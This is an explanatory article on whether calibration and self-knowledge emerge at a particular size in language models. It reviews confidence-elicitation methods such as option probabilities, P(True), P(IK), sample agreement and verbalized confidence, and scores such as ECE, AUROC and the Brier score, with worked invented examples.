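# Testing Whether Calibration Emerges at a Particular Size in Language Models

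## Calibration, self-knowledge and the claim that they emerge with size

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Some studies have reported that calibration, or the wider ability to identify questions it cannot answer correctly, appears only in models above a certain size. Researchers use "calibration" and "emergence" in more than one sense, so a test of this claim needs to define both terms.

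*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) put the trivia question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" to a model built by the AI company Anthropic. The answer is Idaho. A small model has probably not retained so obscure a fact, so if it is well calibrated it would reply with a low-confidence guess, such as "Texas, 5%", or with "I don't know". A large model is more likely to have retained the fact and might reply "Idaho, 60%". Both models may be perfectly calibrated even though only the large one is right, because calibration depends on how well stated confidence matches accuracy over many questions. The small model should get about one in twenty of its 5% answers right, and the large model about six in ten of its 60% answers. Anthropic's model, which was large for its time, gave itself an 18% chance of answering the rodeo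 question correctly.

Size usually means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Developers often release a family of models, such as Qwen2.5, in several sizes that are built and trained in similar ways. Many families offer each size in two versions: a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation.

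Further training can disturb calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly miscalibrated after training that rewarded replies people preferred, although a single adjustment that made the probabilities less extreme largely fixed this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for instruction-tuned models or for any model that reasons step by step before answering. The "emergence" in that paper's subtitle refers to calibration appearing as a by-product of learning to predict text, not at a particular size.

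### Calibration, discrimination and self-knowledge

Calibration is a property of averages, so a model can be calibrated even if its confidence reveals nothing about any single answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, a model with 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This model discriminates perfectly, but anyone who trusts the 99% will be badly misled.

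Two scores measure these properties separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, and 0 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 means no discrimination. The model that always gives 0.6 has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The model that gives 100% or 99% has an AUROC of 1, but its ECE is about 0.5 if half its answers are wrong.

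Researchers sometimes use "calibration" for properties that calibration scores do not measure. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) calls its AUROC score "Calibration-AUC" and reports on "calibration", although AUROC measures discrimination. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses "epistemic calibration" for the match between how assertive a model's wording is and how certain the model is internally. A model could match its wording to its internal certainty and still be wrong far more often than either suggests.

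Self-knowledge is a broader notion than calibration. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish P(True), the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is true, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability it gives that it can answer the question at all. Accurate P(IK) estimates need not show self-knowledge, since a model might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, they compared two 12B models trained on different texts, using questions that only one of the two answered correctly. One model gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to the questions that only it could answer and 0.41 to those that only the other could; for the other model the figures were 0.48 and 0.41. So the estimates carried some information about the particular model, but not much.

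### Uncertainty that knowledge can remove

Low confidence can come from chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. They could resolve their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary, but their uncertainty about the coin would remain however much they knew.

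The same division applies to language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no additional text would let a model predict a fair coin better than 50%. But more informative training examples, or suitable examples in the prompt, may reduce epistemic uncertainty. For instance, when Kadavath and colleagues placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the rodeo question, the same model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78%, because the article supplied information the model had lacked.

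This distinction determines what should change as models grow. A larger model has reason to be more confident about rodeo museums, but not about a coin flip. Lucky guesses can also look like partial knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, with the example of a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks a number at random, it will be right about three times in four.

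Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more information could remove, but this definition needs qualifying. Hüllermeier and Waegeman admit that "reducible" becomes blurry on closer inspection, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows why with a constructed example. Every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the question concerns another region, where a hidden fact fixes the label. A single example from the second region would settle the question, but no number of examples from the first would help. By analogy, a model can be trained on any amount of the kind of text it has already seen and still lack a fact that such text never contains.

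### The 2022 table entry

The best-known statement that calibration depends on a model reaching a certain size is one line in a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend among the smaller models. Performance on such an ability stays near chance up to some threshold of size and then rises well above chance.

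Their table lists abilities together with the scale at which each first appeared. The line in question reads "Calibration via P(True)" and gives 52 billion parameters and 2.6E+23 training operations, that is, 2.6 × 10²³. It cites the work of Kadavath and colleagues. The figure for operations agrees with the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in training: 6 × 52 billion × 850 billion comes to 2.65 × 10²³. (An appendix to the same paper prints 2.65E+22, a misprint that makes the figure ten times too small.)

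This entry compares two ways of measuring a model's confidence and does not establish how well calibrated the models below 52B were. Wei and colleagues judged techniques by a different criterion from tasks, counting a technique as emergent if it brings no benefit over the baseline until the model is large enough. The technique here was P(True), in which a model proposes an answer and then judges whether that answer is true. The baseline was the more standard method of measuring confidence by the probability of the correct option compared with the other options. P(True) overtook the baseline only in the 52B model, the largest of the four that Anthropic had tested.

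The original experiments, on models of 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters, suggest that calibration improves gradually. Kadavath and colleagues reported that it improved with size in almost all cases, and the definition of emergence rules out an improvement already visible among the smaller models. Even for the narrow claim, the 52B figure is imprecise, because no model between 12B and 52B was tested and P(True) could have taken the lead anywhere in that range.

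Wei and colleagues wrote that their thresholds could change, since better data, architecture or training might bring an ability to smaller models. They cited instruction tuning, which at first seemed to help only at 68B parameters. Other researchers soon made it work in an 11B model of a different design. Wei and colleagues also conceded that an all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look sudden.

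### Three things that "calibration emerges" can mean

The claim that calibration emerges at some size may mean that the gap between confidence and accuracy closes at that size, that the model begins to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or that its outputs begin to express uncertainty through a number, a hedge or a refusal to answer. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

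Calibration can improve with size because accuracy rises, even if stated confidence stays high throughout. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5B to 14B to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence as a number. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ECE in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.50 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 14B. Accuracy rose from 34% to 92% over the same range, while the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on every task.

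If the gap closes that way, the size at which it closes must depend on how hard the questions are, and it does. The 7B model's ECE was 0.04 on ARC-Challenge and 0.21 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In some subjects the gap may not close at all. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images remained heavily overconfident from 2B to more than 30B. In fifteen comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, calibration improved with size in eight and worsened in seven. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a good deal of earlier work supports the common view that larger models are better calibrated. Its own measures of how confidence holds up when the language varies improved only mildly and inconsistently with size.

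Discrimination follows a different pattern. In Shen's data, stated confidence had an AUROC close to 0.5 in models below 2B and reached only 0.63 to 0.66 in the best cases. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports that scale often improves discrimination but doesn't guarantee it, and that AUROC may be near chance even when ECE is low.

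Kapikiran and colleagues found no threshold in the range they studied. They compared five models, from Ministral-3-3B up to GPT-4.1, and measured confidence using the probabilities each model assigned when judging its own answers. Accuracy rose steadily with size, but AUROC stayed within a narrow band. With one of their methods, on medical exam questions, the 3B model was right 19% of the time with an AUROC of 0.74, against 45% and 0.66 for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4.1 had the higher best AUROC, 0.71 against 0.62 for the 3B model. These results are only suggestive, because the five models come from different developers and the comparison across sizes uses whichever of nine methods worked best for each model on each set of questions. Still, the 3B model's discrimination was well above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discrimination begins only at some much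 larger size.

A model may fail to say that it is unsure even when it has the information internally. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared internal and stated confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. On clean images, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. The model was right 99% of the time on these images, so both figures rest on few errors. Size alone does not seem to close this gap. Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4, a far larger model, judge whether political statements were true, and found only a weak relation between its internal certainty and how assertive its explanations sounded. A model can also express doubt without separating right answers from wrong ones, as when it hedges every answer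 and users can't tell which ones to check.

### Why the answer matters for small models

People increasingly use small models where nobody checks each answer. Shen lists private servers that hold confidential data, devices with no connection, and pipelines where sending every query to a larger model would cost too much. Small models also make the most mistakes, so whoever deploys one must decide which answers to let through and which to pass to a person. Kapikiran and colleagues argue that a system that reliably signals its uncertainty can be deployed even if it is often wrong, because it can abstain. If a system's confidence is uninformative, no threshold for abstaining makes it safe.

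Which ability a model needs depends on how it is used. Servajean and Servajean distinguish AI that decides alone from AI that advises people. A system that decides alone must estimate its uncertainty and act on it, while an adviser must also report it. The 2B image model could therefore suit an automatic process that reads its internal probabilities, but it would be a poor adviser to someone who relied on what it stated. Yona and colleagues add that in agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine, awareness of uncertainty governs when to look something up and how far to trust the results.

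A small gap between confidence and accuracy helps little by itself. Shen fitted a simple correction to each model's stated confidence, using 200 questions with known answers. This lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B on ARC-Challenge to 0.02, the same as the 14B model's uncorrected score. But the 0.5B model was still right only a third of the time, and its AUROC remained 0.52. Of the 22 combinations of model and task, only three met a statistical guarantee that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong, and none met a guarantee of 10%. All three used Qwen2.5 at 7B or 14B.

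Even a model that is moderately good at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones must withhold many correct answers to greatly reduce its error rate. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to lower its error rate from 25% to 5%. That share was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

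## Choosing how to read a model's confidence

Measuring calibration or discrimination requires a confidence for each answer. There are at least six ways to get one from a language model, and they can give widely different values for the same question. The choice of method can therefore determine whether small models appear to lack an ability.

Suppose a researcher asks a small instruction-tuned model for the capital of Australia. The model leans towards Sydney, but the answer is Canberra. The table gives invented results for the six methods and lists the access each one needs.

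| Method | Access needed | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.48 for Sydney |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many repeated calls | 0.60 that Sydney is right |
| P(IK) | The model's parameters, and further training | 0.34 that the model can answer |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, several calls | 0.60 for Sydney |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only, one or two calls | 0.95 for Sydney |
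| Abstention | Text only, one call | Answers "Sydney" |

The same model looks unsure by its option probabilities and almost certain by its own statement.

### Probabilities over the answer options

The researcher lists the options with letters, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. For example, the model might give 0.30 to A (Canberra), 0.36 to B (Sydney), 0.06 to C (Melbourne) and 0.03 to D (Perth), with the remaining 0.25 going to other tokens. Dividing these four probabilities by their total, 0.75, gives 0.40, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.04, so the model's confidence in Sydney is 0.48.

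Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial to show the model the options before it answers. Otherwise, the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

This method suits base models because the researcher can read each letter's probability regardless of what the model would have written. But the model must connect each letter with its option. If it can't, the probabilities may reflect only a preference for certain letters. Kadavath and colleagues left out models below 800M parameters because those models did poorly on many of the tests. Two simple checks are to add up the letters' probabilities (0.75 here) and to reorder the options to see whether the preferred answer stays the same.

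Option probabilities are also relative, so a model may give 0.9 to one option only because the others are worse. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and even their 52B model chose the new option too rarely.

For questions without answer options, researchers often combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They usually use the geometric mean, which does not penalize long answers. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

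### P(True)

To measure P(True), the researcher uses a second prompt to show the model the question and the model's own proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researcher then divides the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. If the model gives 0.42 to A and 0.28 to B, P(True) is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60.

The way a researcher reads confidence matters when models split text into tokens differently. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reads the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" directly, adding up those of their common spellings, such as versions in capitals or with a leading space. If a provider hides token probabilities, a researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the model replies "True", as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*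 (2026) describes.

The method works only if the model can follow a question about an answer. A model that cannot will give much the same number every time. Even in the larger models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. A small base model tested without examples may therefore seem unable to recognize its errors when it has only failed to follow the prompt.

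A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models from 4B to 70B, showing each model the same answer either as its own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, P(True) was 0.16 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply.

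### P(IK) from a trained head

P(IK) needs training, so Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and marked each one right or wrong. They added a "head" to the model, an extra output that gives a single number after the model reads the question. They trained the head and the model together to predict the share of right answers. If 9 of the 30 answers to a question about Australia's capital were "Canberra", the target would be 0.30, and a prediction of 0.34 would be close.

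The head needs no written reply, so this method can test a model that can't state a number. A program must still be able to mark the sampled answers, so Kadavath and colleagues put ten worked examples before each trivia question.

A low score may reflect the head's training instead of the model's knowledge. A 52B model that learned P(IK) from trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on Lambada, a story-completion test. Training on four kinds of task, including Lambada, raised the AUROC on Lambada to 0.85. A fair comparison of sizes would use the same training questions and the same number of samples for every model. Even then, a good result shows only that training can extract the information, which the model may not use when it answers.

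### Agreement among repeated samples

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, must be above zero. Suppose ten replies contain "Sydney" five times, "Sydney, New South Wales" once, "Canberra" three times and "Melbourne" once. Grouping the two forms of Sydney gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the largest share, here 0.6, as the confidence.

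Semantic entropy uses all the groups. It equals −Σ q log₂ q, where q is each group's share of the answers, which gives 1.30 bits in the example. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. Without grouping, the entropy would be 1.69 bits, and the model would look less sure only because it had worded one answer in two ways.

The method works with any model, base or instruction-tuned, that gives short answers a program can recognize. It doesn't work with models that go off topic, and free-text answers require another tool to identify which ones mean the same thing.

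Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, applied semantic entropy to models of 360M to 1B parameters. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D to a question whose answer was B. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits out of a possible 2.32. Mudgal reports that the probabilities of the answer's tokens showed no uncertainty, and concludes that such probabilities are useless in models this small. But if D had a probability close to 1, three of the five samples would hardly have given other letters, so the two results conflict. The tests also used only 20 to 50 questions each, so they are weak evidence against token probabilities.

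Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Mudgal found that Gemma3-1B repeated its wrong answers, which left its semantic entropy near zero. Larger models also repeat wrong answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two commercial models 99 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each question. One model answered nine questions wrong, and all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer on four of them. The other answered eight wrong, and all three agreed on two.

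### Verbalized confidence

The researcher asks the model to state its confidence either along with its answer or in a second turn. A program then extracts the number. In the example, the model writes "Sydney, 95%". Some prompts ask for words such as "likely" instead, which the researcher converts to probabilities.

This method demands the most of the model, which must follow the format, use the scale sensibly and put whatever internal information it has into its reply. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, got no stated confidence from the base version of Llama-3-8B with a plain question-and-answer prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did score stated confidence in base models, using prompts that asked for it, so whether base models must be excluded depends partly on the prompt.

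Cacioli also tested seven instruction-tuned models, with 3B to 9B parameters, on 524 trivia questions. On average, 92% of the readable replies gave a confidence of 95% or more. Confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones only modestly, with AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68, and that separation came from the few replies below the 95% level.

Results were worse when the models chose from ten verbal classes, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five models that had answered most questions correctly when asked to give their confidence as a number got fewer than 5% right. The prompt, as printed, includes an instruction to give a confidence class but none to answer the question, which may explain much of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B still got 65% right, but only among the 31% of its replies that the program could parse.

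Unreadable replies can bias a comparison even when they are few. With the numerical prompt, Cacioli's program could not read the confidence for 19% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Researchers who drop such replies are no longer testing all models on the same questions, so they should report the share they dropped for each size.

As with the 2B image model, a language model's internal activity may contain better information than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in models' internal activity and stated confidence along another. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means no overlap.

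### How the scale changes stated confidence

Most prompts use a confidence scale from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether another scale would work better. They gave six large models questions from MMLU (exams in 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA. They varied only the ends of the scale in the prompt, and converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1.

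On the usual scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang measured self-knowledge with meta-d′, a measure of discrimination used in psychology. They split the replies into high and low confidence at a cut-off. Let H be the share of right answers that had high confidence, and F the share of wrong answers that did. Meta-d′ is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share to a position on the normal curve. It is about 1 if H is 84% and F is 50%, and 0 if the shares are equal.

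This part of the study compared five scales that start at 0 and added Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smallest model in the study. The table shows meta-d′ for three of the seven models.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 0–10 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 0–20 | 1.92 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| 0–50 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| 0–100 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.40 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for all seven models. Raising a scale's minimum to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered meta-d′ in every model, because they kept choosing numbers near the top. The models still favored round numbers when the range was unusual. On a scale of 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of replies were multiples of five. On a scale of 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time.

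Part of the 0–20 scale's advantage may come from the cut-offs for "high confidence", which Dai and Wang set at 0.9 and 0.95 of the scale's maximum. With the 0.9 cut-off, only scores of 19 or 20 count as high confidence on the 0–20 scale, and only a score of 5 counts on the 0–5 scale. But ECE, which does not use these cut-offs, also fell with the 0–20 scale, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Qwen3-30B.

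Dai and Wang also report an M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.79 when the confidence scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20. Normally d′ measures ability at the task itself, so dividing by it adjusts for how hard the questions are. Dai and Wang instead calculate d′ from the same confidence reports at a different cut-off, so their ratio does not make this adjustment in the usual way.

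It is unclear whether a better confidence scale would help even smaller models. In Cacioli's test, the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 replies.

### Abstention

The researcher tells the model that it may reply "I don't know" and records which questions it declines. The researcher can then measure how many questions the model answers and how often those answers are wrong. This method cannot be used to compute an ECE, because it shows only whether the model answered each question, not how confident it was.

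Measuring confidence by whether a model abstains can miss doubt that its probabilities reveal. For example, a model that assigns 0.45 to "Sydney" and 0.20 to "I don't know" will answer "Sydney" with no sign of doubt if it always writes the most likely reply. The method also requires the model to follow an instruction that allows it to decline, which excludes most base models unless the prompt includes examples of declining. A small model that never declines may therefore be certain, or it may be failing to follow the instruction.

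Reading the probability of the abstaining option avoids part of this problem. Kapikiran and colleagues showed models a list of their own sampled answers and added "None of the above", but did not let the models choose it. They used its probability only to lower the confidence score. This raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons, six of them with the 3B model. So the probability of an abstaining option may still help measure a model's uncertainty, even if the model tends not to choose that option.

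### Training a final confidence and a warning during reasoning

A model can also learn to express its uncertainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One states its confidence after its final answer. The other writes the word "uncertain" in angle brackets when it reaches a doubtful step in its reasoning.

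In the first version, the reward was p for a right answer with confidence p and −p for a wrong one. Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, ECE was 0.340 for the untrained model's P(True) and 0.036 for the trained model's stated confidence.

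The reward does not guarantee this result. If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is (2q − 1)p, which is highest at p = 1 when q is above one half and at p = 0 when q is below it. A model that maximized this reward would never state a confidence of 0.7. Calibration also varied with the questions. ECE was 0.03 on Natural Questions, which are real search queries, but 0.21 on the trivia set TriviaQA.

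For the version that writes warnings, the rewards were:

- 5 for a right answer without a warning
- 3.5 for a right answer with one
- 0 for a wrong answer with one
- −2 for a wrong answer without one

Factual errors without a warning fell from 48.5% of all wrong answers to 4.3%. Based on the published averages over six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers with a warning rose from about 46% to 82%, but the share of right answers with one also rose, from about 3% to 36%. The gap between the two shares grew from 43 to 46 percentage points, so by this measure the training only slightly improved how well warnings separated wrong answers from right ones. The training also taught the model the required format. The share of replies that ended with the required answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%, which probably accounts for part of the gain in accuracy from 18% to 29%.

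A final confidence helps someone decide whether to accept an answer, while a warning during reasoning can trigger a search before the model commits to an answer. When Guo and colleagues let each version look up evidence, the one with the final confidence answered 41.6% of questions exactly right and searched on 48% of them. The version with warnings answered 40.9% exactly right and searched on 61%.

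### Stated confidence and token probabilities since 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so the main comparison was with probabilities estimated from agreement among ten sampled answers. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the estimated probabilities. The advantage was less consistent in Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open model tested. Its stated confidence had a lower ECE on TriviaQA but was worse at ranking the answers.

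Later studies disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) with a stated percentage in base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, with and without the chat format. P(True) had the lower ECE in all 18 comparisons. Their test was harsher than the 2023 test because it asked for confidence in every option, including the three wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence was much better than agreement among samples, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. Those figures come from large models that made only eight or nine errors each.

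Some of the disagreement comes from which text precedes the answer when researchers read its token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five instruction-tuned models of 7B to 9B and changed only the text before each answer. The average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it was better than token confidence read after the bare question but worse than token confidence read after the original prompt. By ECE, changing the text changed which method was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

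Small changes to the wording of the request also affect stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the confidence for between 4% and 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. A difference in confidence between two model sizes is therefore weak evidence of an effect of size if the prompt also changed.

### Matching the method to the claim

Option probabilities are the best starting point for testing whether the gap between confidence and accuracy closes at some model size. They work in base models, and models of every size can answer the same questions in the same format. P(True) with worked examples is a useful second measure because the model judges one answer at a time instead of comparing the options.

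A claim that models begin to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones should be tested with P(True) on free-text questions, with agreement among samples as a check. If both fail in the small models, P(IK) can show whether training can still extract the information needed to make the distinction. A threshold in P(True) but not in P(IK) would suggest that the small models have this information but cannot use it when asked whether their answer is true.

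Only verbalized confidence and abstention directly test the claim that models begin to express uncertainty at a particular size. The comparison should use instruction-tuned models and count unreadable replies separately from confident errors. If stated confidence is uninformative but P(True) is informative, the size at which stated confidence improves is a threshold for expressing uncertainty. It does not show at what size models first had the information.

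## Choosing a score that shows whether the model can tell its errors

Once every answer has a confidence, a researcher must summarize thousands of confidences and outcomes in a few scores. Some of these scores can improve as models get larger even if no model in the family can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An example with three invented models shows which scores have this problem.

- Model A guesses among four options. It is right 25% of the time and always states a confidence of 25%.
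- Model B always states 90%. It comes in three sizes, which are right 30%, 60% and 88% of the time.
- Model C states 90% for half of its answers and 10% for the other half. It is right on 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

Only model C's confidence would help anyone decide which answers to trust.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

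ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Bins with more answers get more weight.

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 25%, so its ECE is 0. Model C's answers fall in two bins, and confidence equals accuracy in each, so its ECE is also 0. Model B's answers all fall in one bin at every size, and its ECE drops from 0.60 to 0.30 to 0.02.

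Model B's confidence is the same at every size, and at no size does it help to find an error. ECE fell only because accuracy rose towards that fixed confidence, though on a graph the fall would look like calibration emerging with size. If a still larger version were right 99% of the time, its ECE would rise again, to 0.09. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, and Shen's models of 0.5B to 14B come close to this pattern.

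### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Each of model A's right answers adds (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, and each wrong one adds 0.25² = 0.0625. A quarter of its answers are right, so the average is 0.1875.

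The score splits into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let group k hold a share w_k of all answers, with confidence p_k and accuracy q_k. The average squared error in the group is q_k(p_k − 1)² + (1 − q_k)p_k². As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, this simplifies to (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k). Averaging over the groups, with ȳ as the overall accuracy, gives:

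Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

- The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite its name, lower is better.
- The second, resolution, measures how far accuracy differs between the groups. Higher is better, because it means that different confidences go with different accuracies.
- The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. It is largest at 50% and has nothing to do with whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

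The split is exact only if all answers in a group have the same confidence. For model C, reliability is 0, resolution is 0.4² = 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.09. Models A and B each have only one group, so their resolution is 0.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution does not depend on direction, meaning whether accuracy rises or falls with stated confidence. If model C swapped its two numbers, stating 10% where it is usually right and 90% where it is usually wrong, its resolution would still be 0.16, but its reliability term would rise to 0.64 and its Brier score to 0.73. Resolution therefore needs to appear beside a score that depends on direction.

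### The Brier skill score

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. Suppose a model states 60% confidence for half its answers and 40% for the rest, and is right at those rates, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Its confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the 0.1875 of model A, which only guesses. Its score is worse because the uncertainty term is higher at 50% accuracy than at model A's 25%. This dependence on accuracy also matters in the dispute over whether smooth Brier scores are evidence against emergence.

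*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which compared calibration across languages, contains an extreme case. Llama-3's ECE was worst in Chinese, at 0.42, yet its Brier score there, 0.196, was almost the best outside English. Its accuracy in Chinese had collapsed, and a model that is nearly always wrong can still have a low Brier score. If it gives every answer 40% confidence and gets them all wrong, its Brier score is only 0.16, even though its confidence is always 40 points too high.

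The Brier skill score compares the model with a forecaster who knows only its overall accuracy and states that number every time:

Skill = 1 − Brier / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)] = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A perfect model scores 1 and the forecaster scores 0. A negative score means the model's confidences are worse than stating its average accuracy every time. Model A scores 0 and model C scores 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. Model B scores −1.71, −0.38 and almost exactly 0 at its three sizes. Its score rises towards 0 as its miscalibration shrinks, but cannot exceed 0 without resolution. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting when models will fail, uses another rescaled Brier score that also gives a perfect model 1 and the forecaster 0.

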